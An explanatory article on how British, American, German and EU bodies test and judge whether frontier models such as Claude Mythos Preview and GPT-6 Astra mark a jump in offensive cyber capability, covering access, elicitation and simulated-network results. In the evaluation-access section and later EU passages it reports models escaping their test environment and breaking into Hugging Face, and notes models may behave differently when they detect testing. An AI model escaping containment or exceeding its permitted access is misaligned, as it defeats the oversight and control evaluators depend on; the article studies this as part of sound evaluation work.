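# How governments assess whether an AI model marks a qualitative capability jump

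## What a capability jump is and who judges it

A capability jump is an advance in artificial intelligence that someone judges to differ in kind from what came before. Most new models are only somewhat better than the last. Governments had to make such a judgement at short notice in April 2026. On 7 April the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that was unusually good at hacking, and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others that maintain important software, so they could fix their own code before models of similar ability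 spread.

Anthropic's staff and outside sceptics disagreed about whether the model posed a new kind of threat or continued an already steep trend. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic called its skill at turning flaws into working attacks "a step-change over previous frontier models" and gave it as a main reason for the restricted release. Sceptics saw this as marketing. *That Mythos Moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, records their argument that bug-finding at scale had been improving steadily anyway, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun's dismissal of the whole reaction as "drama". Within days, before the dispute was settled, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre were discussing the risk to British banks.

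The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to the model and ran its own tests. AISI concluded in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model was "a step up" in a field where performance "was already rapidly improving". Both camps could fairly quote that sentence, because "jump" has at least three meanings and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

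### Three senses of a jump

In the statistical sense, a capability jump is a break in the trend. An analyst plots the scores of successive models against their release dates, fits a line, and measures how far above it the new model lies. The gap is often given in months, as the extra time it would have taken to reach the same score at the old pace. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used this approach in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It pooled about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), most of them about writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a known flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval ran from 3 to 13 months, so it is much more certain that the model was ahead of the trend than how far ahead it was.

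Even when a model clearly departs from the trend line, assessors can't tell whether it is a lone outlier or the start of a steeper trend until more models arrive. In May 2026, AISI thought Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 might be "an isolated break" or part of a new, faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

A model can also do a task that no model had done before. Mythos Preview was the first to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Such firsts are easy to report, but they are also easy to overinterpret, because the test's designer chose what counts as finishing and a modest gain in skill may be enough to get a model there. Being the second model to finish also means little. GPT-5.5 finished the same exercise soon afterwards, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*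 reports that AISI inferred the recent gains were not confined to one family of models.

When a model is the first to pass a test, the result is stronger evidence of a capability jump if the testers had said beforehand that they did not expect it. AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. Two OpenAI models had broken it by the start of December, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

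Security ministries mostly care about the remaining sense, a change in what attackers or defenders can do in practice. That depends on much besides the model, including the price of a run, who has access, and how well typical targets are defended. Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, treated Mythos Preview as a change of this kind. Computer Weekly's *UK to build 'national cyber shield' to protect against AI cyber threats* reports his speech, in which he asked for a "fundamentally different approach" to protecting critical infrastructure and invited AI companies to help build automated defences. A test score alone cannot establish such a change. The test networks AISI used in April had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI said it could not be sure the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

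The search for software flaws shows that a model can be a jump in one of these senses but not in another. Epoch AI found that the count of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities across 21 notable organisations exceeded its 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. Whatever the cause, this was a practical change for the people who had to write and install the patches. But much of the increase may have come from greater spending. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library that had reportedly already been through several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. So the consequences changed in finding flaws without a demonstrated break in the trend, while the evidence for a break in writing exploits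 is fairly strong. If a minister asks only whether Mythos Preview was a jump, the same data can support either answer, depending on which sense is meant.

### Who measures and who decides

Britain assigns measurement and advice to separate bodies. The AI Security Institute, which does the measuring, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with over 100 technical staff. It was founded in 2023 and had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in chemistry and biology as well as cyber. The department's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents the trends report as data for decision makers and states that it is not intended to make policy recommendations.

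The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises on cyber threats. In an interview for BCS's *Securing the age of AI*, the NCSC said that responsibility for safety testing lies largely with AISI, and that it works with AISI where the testing overlaps with its own role as the national technical authority for cyber security. The NCSC also adds its own judgement to AISI's results. When AISI published the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British company networks on their own. No test had measured this, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) makes clear that Haigh was reasoning from the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

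The United States separates measuring from deciding more sharply. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does the measuring. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, and assesses both American and foreign systems. It is also charged with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. AISI's published mission includes no similar task.

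The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, and NIST (2025) announced its change to CAISI in June 2025. NIST's page for it is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though older assessments listed there still use CAISI, which remains the familiar acronym. The likely cause is a presidential order of September 2026 that told agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* describes. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* points out that, for now, the order applies the new term to the same technologies that the statutory definition of AI already covered, so the centre's new name is not an official finding that any model has made a capability jump.

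In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) judges whether an AI model marks a jump in cyber capability. Under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, as published in the Federal Register (2026), the NSA's director determines which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmarking process. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* names the departments that build the process: the Treasury, the Department of War through the NSA, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency. They consult others, including the Commerce Department through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it notable that the final decision rests with an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body like NIST. Because the process is classified, outsiders cannot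 read and criticise the benchmarks behind a designation as they can the published work of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Other governments have to judge with less evidence. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security expected Mythos Preview to have significant implications for the threat situation. But its president, Claudia Plattner, said in April that her staff had not been able to test the model and knew how it worked from conversations with its developers, as the news agency dpa reported in *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026). An agency in that position assesses the developer's account at least as much as the model. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* includes a joint statement, issued by the end of June, in which Britain and Germany discuss working together to understand the risks of advanced AI.

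The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, regulates general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It can demand information from developers, whereas AISI and CAISI rely on agreements with them. China has no single counterpart to any of these bodies. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reviews generative AI services before companies offer them to the public, and state-linked institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology do technical testing.

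### The vocabulary of testing

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so a model can lose the label as better ones appear. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that performs well generally and is strikingly capable at computer security. Anthropic traces its hacking ability to its skill in coding and reasoning. A government that watched only for purpose-built hacking tools would have missed this general-purpose model. Most frontier models run on their developers' computers, but the developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone can run the model, test it or remove its protections.

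Cyber testers use two main kinds of exercise. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. Success is unambiguous, and the tasks come in grades of difficulty (AISI has four, from "technical non-expert" to "expert"), but each one tests a skill in isolation. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines, on which an attacker has to link many steps, such as exploring the network, stealing a password, moving to the next machine and taking control. Testers can measure how far along the chain a model gets, so they learn something even from a failed attempt.

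Every score also depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance. Elicitation covers the prompts, the tools and software that connect the model to a computer, the number of attempts, and the token budget. Tokens are the fragments of words in which models read and write text, and the budget caps how many a model may use in one attempt. In its April evaluation, the AI Security Institute allowed 2.5 million tokens on the easier capture-the-flag tasks, 50 million on the harder ones and 100 million on the ranges. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100 million limit. Careless elicitation makes a strong model look weak, and if testers change their method between two models, the effect on scores can be mistaken for a difference in capability.

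Public versions of frontier models refuse many requests for help with attacks. To find out what a model can do, testers therefore ask the developer for a safeguards-off version, with the refusals and misuse filters reduced or removed. Tests of this version measure the model's ability, but a separate test is needed to show how much of that ability a criminal could get out of the public version.

Uplift is how much better a person performs with the model than without it. Researchers measure it by comparing people who have the model with similar people who lack it. In the range tests the model works alone, and AISI did not measure in its Zero Energy work how much the models could help a human attacker. A model that fails alone may still greatly help an expert who can get it past the step where it gets stuck, while one that succeeds in the laboratory may add little for an expert who could have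 done the job anyway.

### From access to an official judgement

The Zero Energy case of December 2026 illustrates the whole process, which starts with access to the models. In Britain, access depends on the developer's consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary. In October 2026, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, AISI was again receiving major American models before their release. For Zero Energy, AISI had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards disabled.

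AISI gave each model a starting machine and an objective but no login credentials. The two Astra models reached the objective on every attempt that ran to its end, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did. This was the first such contrast, and it contradicted AISI's own forecast. AISI interpreted the results as "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

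The testers also looked for their own mistakes and found a serious one. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a misconfigured router had let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, which AISI compared to starting inside a network that had already been breached. One standard Windows protection was also off for technical reasons, and nobody was monitoring the network. These faults made the models look more capable. However, AISI thought that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide might have raised the scores further.

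The NCSC gave its judgement only after this. Haigh called the result a significant step up and told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also said the test did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. A written verdict can include such limits, whereas the American designation is a yes or a no. Because the American benchmarks are secret, a foreign government that learns the answer cannot check whether the test had a flaw such as a misconfigured router.

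## How evaluators get access to a model

AISI could find the faulty router in Zero Energy because it had built the network and run the test itself, on copies of models supplied by OpenAI. Few governments can run such tests. Britain and the United States test models that developers agree to share. The European Union gained the legal power to demand access in August 2026, four months after European agencies had to judge Claude Mythos Preview without being able to test it. Governments need no permission, however, to test open-weight models.

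### What an evaluator needs

"Access" can mean anything from an ordinary user account to a copy of the model on a government's computers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the Commission may ask for when it evaluates a general-purpose model. The list includes an API (an interface for sending requests to the model from software), the source code, the model's weights (its parameters), the computers that host it, and as much access as the developer's employees have.

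Testers need access before release so that, if they find a dangerous ability, the developer can add protections and software makers can patch their products before the public is exposed to the risk. Testers also need time to build new tests. AISI spent five months building one, Zero Energy, so a government that has a model for only a few weeks (the US scheme allows up to 30 days) must mostly use tests it already has. If the model solves all of them, the government can't tell how far the model's abilities exceed what the tests measure.

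Evaluators also need a version of the model without safeguards, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The European regulation does not mention safeguards, but it forbids technical constraints that "materially impede" an evaluation, which would plausibly include refusal filters.

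Failures are hard to interpret when testers have a small computing budget or make few attempts. Mythos Preview's April score on the ranges was only a lower bound because the model was still improving when it reached AISI's token limit. If a model fails three independent attempts at a task, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a true success rate above about 63%. After ten failures, they can rule out a rate above about 26%. The Commission can therefore specify how fast a developer's service must respond and how many requests it must handle.

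Most frontier models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and testers who cannot see it may misread a result. A model may fail because a task is too hard, or because it treated the task as a test and behaved differently. It may also succeed in a way the testers did not intend. In July 2026, models in an OpenAI cyber evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, they were looking for help with the benchmark they were supposed to solve. A tester who saw only final answers could have counted an answer obtained that way as a success. The European regulation covers access to "inspect and modify the system state" while a model is running, which is broad enough to include its reasoning.

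Information about a model's training helps evaluators check whether the test tasks, or published solutions to them, were in the training data. If they were, a high score may partly reflect memorization. Without this information, evaluators can reduce the risk by writing new tasks, but they can't check old ones for it. They also can't tell whether a gain came from a larger training run or a new method, so they have less idea how soon other developers will match it.

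Finally, testers may need to hide their work from the developer. A developer that records every request can see the test tasks and could train its next model on them, even by accident. When the Commission evaluates a model, it may require the developer to switch off any logging that would track the evaluation. An intelligence agency's test tasks may be secret, which is one reason to test in a classified environment.

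### Access by agreement in the United States

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American testing agreements in 2024, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. On 5 May 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

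The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before release, keep testing them afterwards, and do other research with the developers. They also support testing in classified environments. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, so a specialist in a particular weapon or military network can help judge a result without CAISI having to employ one.

By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. This shows that developers cooperate, but NIST counted pre-release and post-release tests together, and did not say how many came early enough to influence a launch or how thorough each one was.

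CAISI also lacks the staff and computing power that large technology companies have for rigorous testing, according to Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She thought the new partnerships could help by bringing more resources (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). If so, CAISI depends on the developers for some of its testing resources as well as for the models.

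Tim Kosiba, deputy director of the National Security Agency, said on 27 August 2026, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* points out that "access" could mean using a model through a company's service, running a version inside a government system, or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. Only some of these arrangements would help the NSA judge whether a new model marks a capability jump. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model.

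The NSA cannot compel developers to give it access, because the June executive order set up a voluntary scheme and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing or approval of new models. It can also lose access it already has. The agency was using versions of Mythos experimentally, partly to test the defences of US military networks, while the Pentagon and Anthropic were in a legal dispute over limits on military use. Parts of the NSA then temporarily lost access to a later model, Mythos 5, during a separate dispute between Anthropic and the administration over export controls.

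### Britain's reliance on goodwill

AISI has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, and only legislation could give it that power. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that the institute therefore relies on the goodwill of frontier developers, and that this goodwill is no longer certain.

In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. A senior American official said the aim was to make US systems secure before sharing the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official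 confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

By then, AISI had already missed at least one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not provide and said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee earlier that month. But he said AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and that its "trusted relationships" let it test a range of models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps".

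This reply is partly right. If several developers reach a new level of skill at about the same time, a government can learn a lot about that level from one of their models. But the reply assumes that the model AISI missed was not well ahead of the ones it tested, and AISI would need to test that model to find out. The December result has the same limitation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that both models that solved Zero Energy came from OpenAI, and that AISI planned further tests with other companies' models.

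Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that AISI would again be able to test leading models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between press reports of the request and press reports of its reversal. The real gap was probably longer, because Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 earlier. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan, when asked how durable the new arrangement was, said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

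The episode supports the critics' conclusion, though for a slightly different reason from the one they stress. The developers were still interested in working with AISI, but their own government had asked them to wait. A British law would not remove that pressure, and an American company facing conflicting demands from the two governments might keep its newest model out of Britain.

### Europe's judgement of Mythos Preview without access

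In April 2026 most European governments had neither a legal power nor a working relationship they could use to get access to a model. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies about Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Only Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, declined to say whether it was in contact with the company. The Commission's AI Office talked regularly with Anthropic under a voluntary code of practice, but the Commission did not say whether the talks covered Mythos.

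Some of the other agencies may have had conversations they did not want to disclose. Still, The Decoder concluded that European authorities had almost no insight into the model, and blamed this less on regulation than on the lack of a European body that could deal with developers on equal technical terms. Staff numbers do not explain the difference, since the AI Office had more than 125 people and AISI had more than 100 technical staff. But the AI Office had rigid pay scales, took months to hire and had struggled to fill senior posts, while AISI could pay above standard government rates.

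The BSI relied on its talks with Anthropic. European agencies could also read Anthropic's technical reports and, within a week of the announcement, AISI's published assessment. These materials were useful, but they can't all support the same claims.

A developer's claims are strongest when others can check them. If Anthropic reports a flaw to a program's maintainers, they can reproduce it, and a national agency can ask them whether it was real and how serious it was. Enough confirmed flaws establish a minimum level of capability, but they don't show how many attempts failed, how much the search cost, how much human experts helped, or whether an older model with the same budget would have found the same flaws. An agency needs those details to tell a capability jump from steady progress, and the developer decides which of them to publish.

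Anthropic described Mythos Preview as "far ahead" of other models in cybersecurity, and AISI's independent tests also found a significant improvement. An agency that relied on Anthropic's description would therefore have been roughly right about the direction of the change. But the tests did not establish how the model would perform against well-defended systems, which was what a ministry most needed to know. An agency could not have learned this from Anthropic either, because the answer depends partly on the defences of its own country's networks.

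How much this matters depends on the decision. Advice to install patches faster is sound whether Mythos Preview was a jump or the next step in a trend, so the BSI could reasonably give a warning on thin evidence. A government needs results it can examine and repeat before it tells banks that a particular defence no longer works, or restricts a product. Britain was in a better position. Narayan said it had already acted on AISI's tests.

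Companies still decided who got access to their models in May, when OpenAI offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission had by then held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting the model. A spokesman would not say whether the Commission had asked for access. He also had not decided, or could not yet announce, which part of the EU would receive OpenAI's model. He gave no details of how officials would keep the model secure, which matters because someone could steal a dangerous model from a regulator that holds it.

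### The European Commission's legal power

The European Commission's power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. *Article 92* of the Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if the information the office has already gathered is insufficient. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after a formal alert from its panel of scientific experts. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

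The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The Commission can then request access, and must state its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the possible fines. A developer that obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The implementing regulation on access has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

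The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It has to consider whether they have had contracts with the model's developer or any other developer in at least the previous 12 months. This guards against an obvious conflict of interest, but it may make it harder to use the most experienced people, since developers hire specialist firms to test their models.

By early December 2026, the Commission had formally requested information from developers, but there was no public sign that it had used Article 92 to demand access to a model. It sent the first requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some of the questions were about developers' use of independent evaluators and their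 monitoring of models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Act requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test those models.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about models that had escaped from their test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press. The companies replied on 24 November. Bloomberg expected a formal investigation to open in December or January, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

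The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Gouin-Peyrot's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported a three-month delay for Anthropic's model. Article 92 assigns evaluations to the AI Office, which is separate from ENISA, so these tests do not show that the Commission had invoked its new power. They could still help the EU protect its own systems, but the tests of Mythos 5 came too late to give an early warning.

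The law is also least certain before a model's release, when a judgement about a capability jump would be most useful. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico in April that the EU had been sidelined over Mythos Preview because Anthropic had not put it on the market. EU guidelines treat some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when a company needs the model to provide a service in the EU. But this may not cover a model that a company is only testing, because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before release.

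The same uncertainty affects the Commission's inquiry into the escaped agents. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. But Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development. According to Hardwareluxx, a Commission official also argued that the Act can apply when a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. That argument would help the Commission investigate an escape, but it would not give evaluators access to a laboratory before one happened.

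## Testing cyber capability on tasks and simulated networks

AISI needs tests hard enough to distinguish a new model from the previous one. It began testing cyber ability in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window. It later moved to capture-the-flag tasks and then to cyber ranges, partly because models kept improving on the existing tests and partly because each kind of test left out something a real attack requires.

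### From questions to simulated networks

In a question-and-answer test, evaluators put hundreds of questions to a model and score the answers automatically. The AI Security Institute described this in 2024 as a common way to assess a model quickly. The tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat, and they show whether a model knows a subject but not whether it can use that knowledge. For example, a model might explain a type of software flaw perfectly but never find one in an unfamiliar program. A correct answer is also weak evidence of danger if the same answer is in a textbook.

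Capture-the-flag tasks require the model to act, and they come in graded levels of difficulty, so testers can track models' progress from one level to the next. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute said that the best models could barely complete beginner tasks two years earlier, and that no model had completed an expert task before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time.

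That 73% is an average over all the tasks, with five attempts at each. A model could reach it by solving about three quarters of the tasks every time and the rest never, or by solving each task on about three quarters of attempts. The difference matters to defenders because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success, and the second model would almost always solve any given task within five attempts.

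Small differences between these averages mean little. On 30 April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the hardest tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Today. Mythos Preview's score had moved by about four points in roughly two weeks, more than the gap between the two models. GPT-5.5 also solved one task in under 11 minutes that AISI thought might take a human expert about 12 hours, but a model's speed on a single task is a poor guide to how it would handle a whole network.

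A capture-the-flag task exercises one skill at a time, and its solver, unlike a real attacker, knows that the system has a flaw that can be found. A real attack can also take dozens of steps, and a mistake at any of them can end the attempt. AISI built its ranges to measure whether a model can get through such a sequence. According to AISI, experts arrange the flaws in a chain, and the model starts with access to the network.

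Even a small chance of failure at each step makes a long attack much less likely to succeed. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model gets one try at each. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it will finish the whole attack in about 3% of attempts (0.9^32). At 96% per step it will finish about 27% of attempts, and at 98% about 52%. These are not estimates for any actual model, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry one. But they show how a model can do well on separate tasks and still almost never finish an attack on a simulated network, and how a fairly small gain in reliability can turn a model that almost never finishes into one that often does.

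Completing a range with a planted chain of flaws shows that a model can find and follow a path that experts laid for it, but not that it could get into a network whose owners had tried to remove every path. If nobody defends the simulated network, the model also does not have to avoid detection.

### Mythos Preview in April and May 2026

AISI tested Mythos Preview on two simulated networks in April. One, "The Last Ones," simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimated that the attack would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts. The next best performer, Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

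The average hides a large split between the model's good and bad runs. Three complete runs account for 96 steps, so for the overall average to be 22, the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly better than Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview failed, then, it got about as far as its predecessor typically did. Unlike the older model, it sometimes got past that point and then completed every step. Whether these ten runs look like steady progress or a jump depends on whether one looks at the average gain of six steps or the three complete takeovers.

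On this range, using ten times as many tokens raised the average number of steps completed by about as much as switching from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens in AISI's earlier tests, and 16 with 100 million in April. Mythos Preview averaged about six steps more than that, also with 100 million tokens.

Mythos Preview failed on the other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network and never reached the industrial equipment, so the failure is almost no evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

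AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems on its own, if someone directed it and it already had access to the network. The evidence supports this narrow conclusion. AISI also warned that ranges without defences would soon become so easy that they could no longer be used to distinguish the strongest models from each other or measure a trend.

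It was proved right within weeks, when AISI retested Mythos Preview in May using a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

With ten attempts each, chance alone could produce a rise from 3 to 6. Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, since it went from unsolved to solved. The retest also shows why an official assessment needs to specify the model's version as well as its name. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Anthropic had given the newer version to its partner organisations. A ministry that read the April assessment and concluded that "Mythos Preview" could not complete an industrial attack would have been wrong about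 the version people were using.

By then a model had solved both ranges, and AISI had no harder one to give it.

### Zero Energy

AISI designed Zero Energy to be a much harder test. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped to review its security design. The network has three separately controlled parts, one each for general business, systems management and research. Its protections include a single sign-on system, a machine reserved for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that automatically blocks suspicious activity on the computers. The models had to gain administrative control of the research part.

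According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the designers of Zero Energy did not plant a route to the target. The NCSC's review did not find a complete one either, as Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports. A model that fails on a range with a planted route has missed something that was there, but if every model had failed on Zero Energy, nobody could have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no way in. A success is much more informative, because the model must have found a path that the people who built the network did not know about. It also makes other models' failures meaningful, because it shows that a route exists.

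AISI tested three OpenAI models, all with their cyber safeguards disabled. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. Mathur reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved it.

| Range | Model | Published | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None (average of 16 of 32 steps) |
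| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 (average of 22 steps) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
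| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

AISI directly compared the Astra models with GPT-5.6 Sol, but not with Mythos Preview. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the December tests show that the Astra models are far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. This is probably true, but the comparison uses results from two different networks.

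According to Engadget, the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. Press reports differed because The Jakarta Post gave the fastest time, just over five hours, and Help Net Security gave the median, 15.4 hours. The median is the right figure for a typical attempt, but the fastest run is useful to defenders who want to know how little time they might have to react. GPT-6 Astra was slower and more expensive, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. These are software running times, so they should not be compared with the 20 hours for The Last Ones, which is an estimate of human work.

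GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI had allowed Mythos Preview in April. So a typical success on the harder network did not require an unusually large token budget. The dollar costs are based on OpenAI's public prices, according to Diario TI. They exclude the work of setting up the attack and the price of obtaining a model without safeguards, which OpenAI does not sell to the public.

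AISI was also struck that the models formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It said that it had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges and took it as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving. For a government asking whether a model differs in kind from the last one, such evidence may be more useful than a score. But some of the new behaviour may come from the new test, because the earlier ranges had planted routes and models had less reason to do original research on them. The fairest comparison is again with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on the same network despite having the same reason to experiment.

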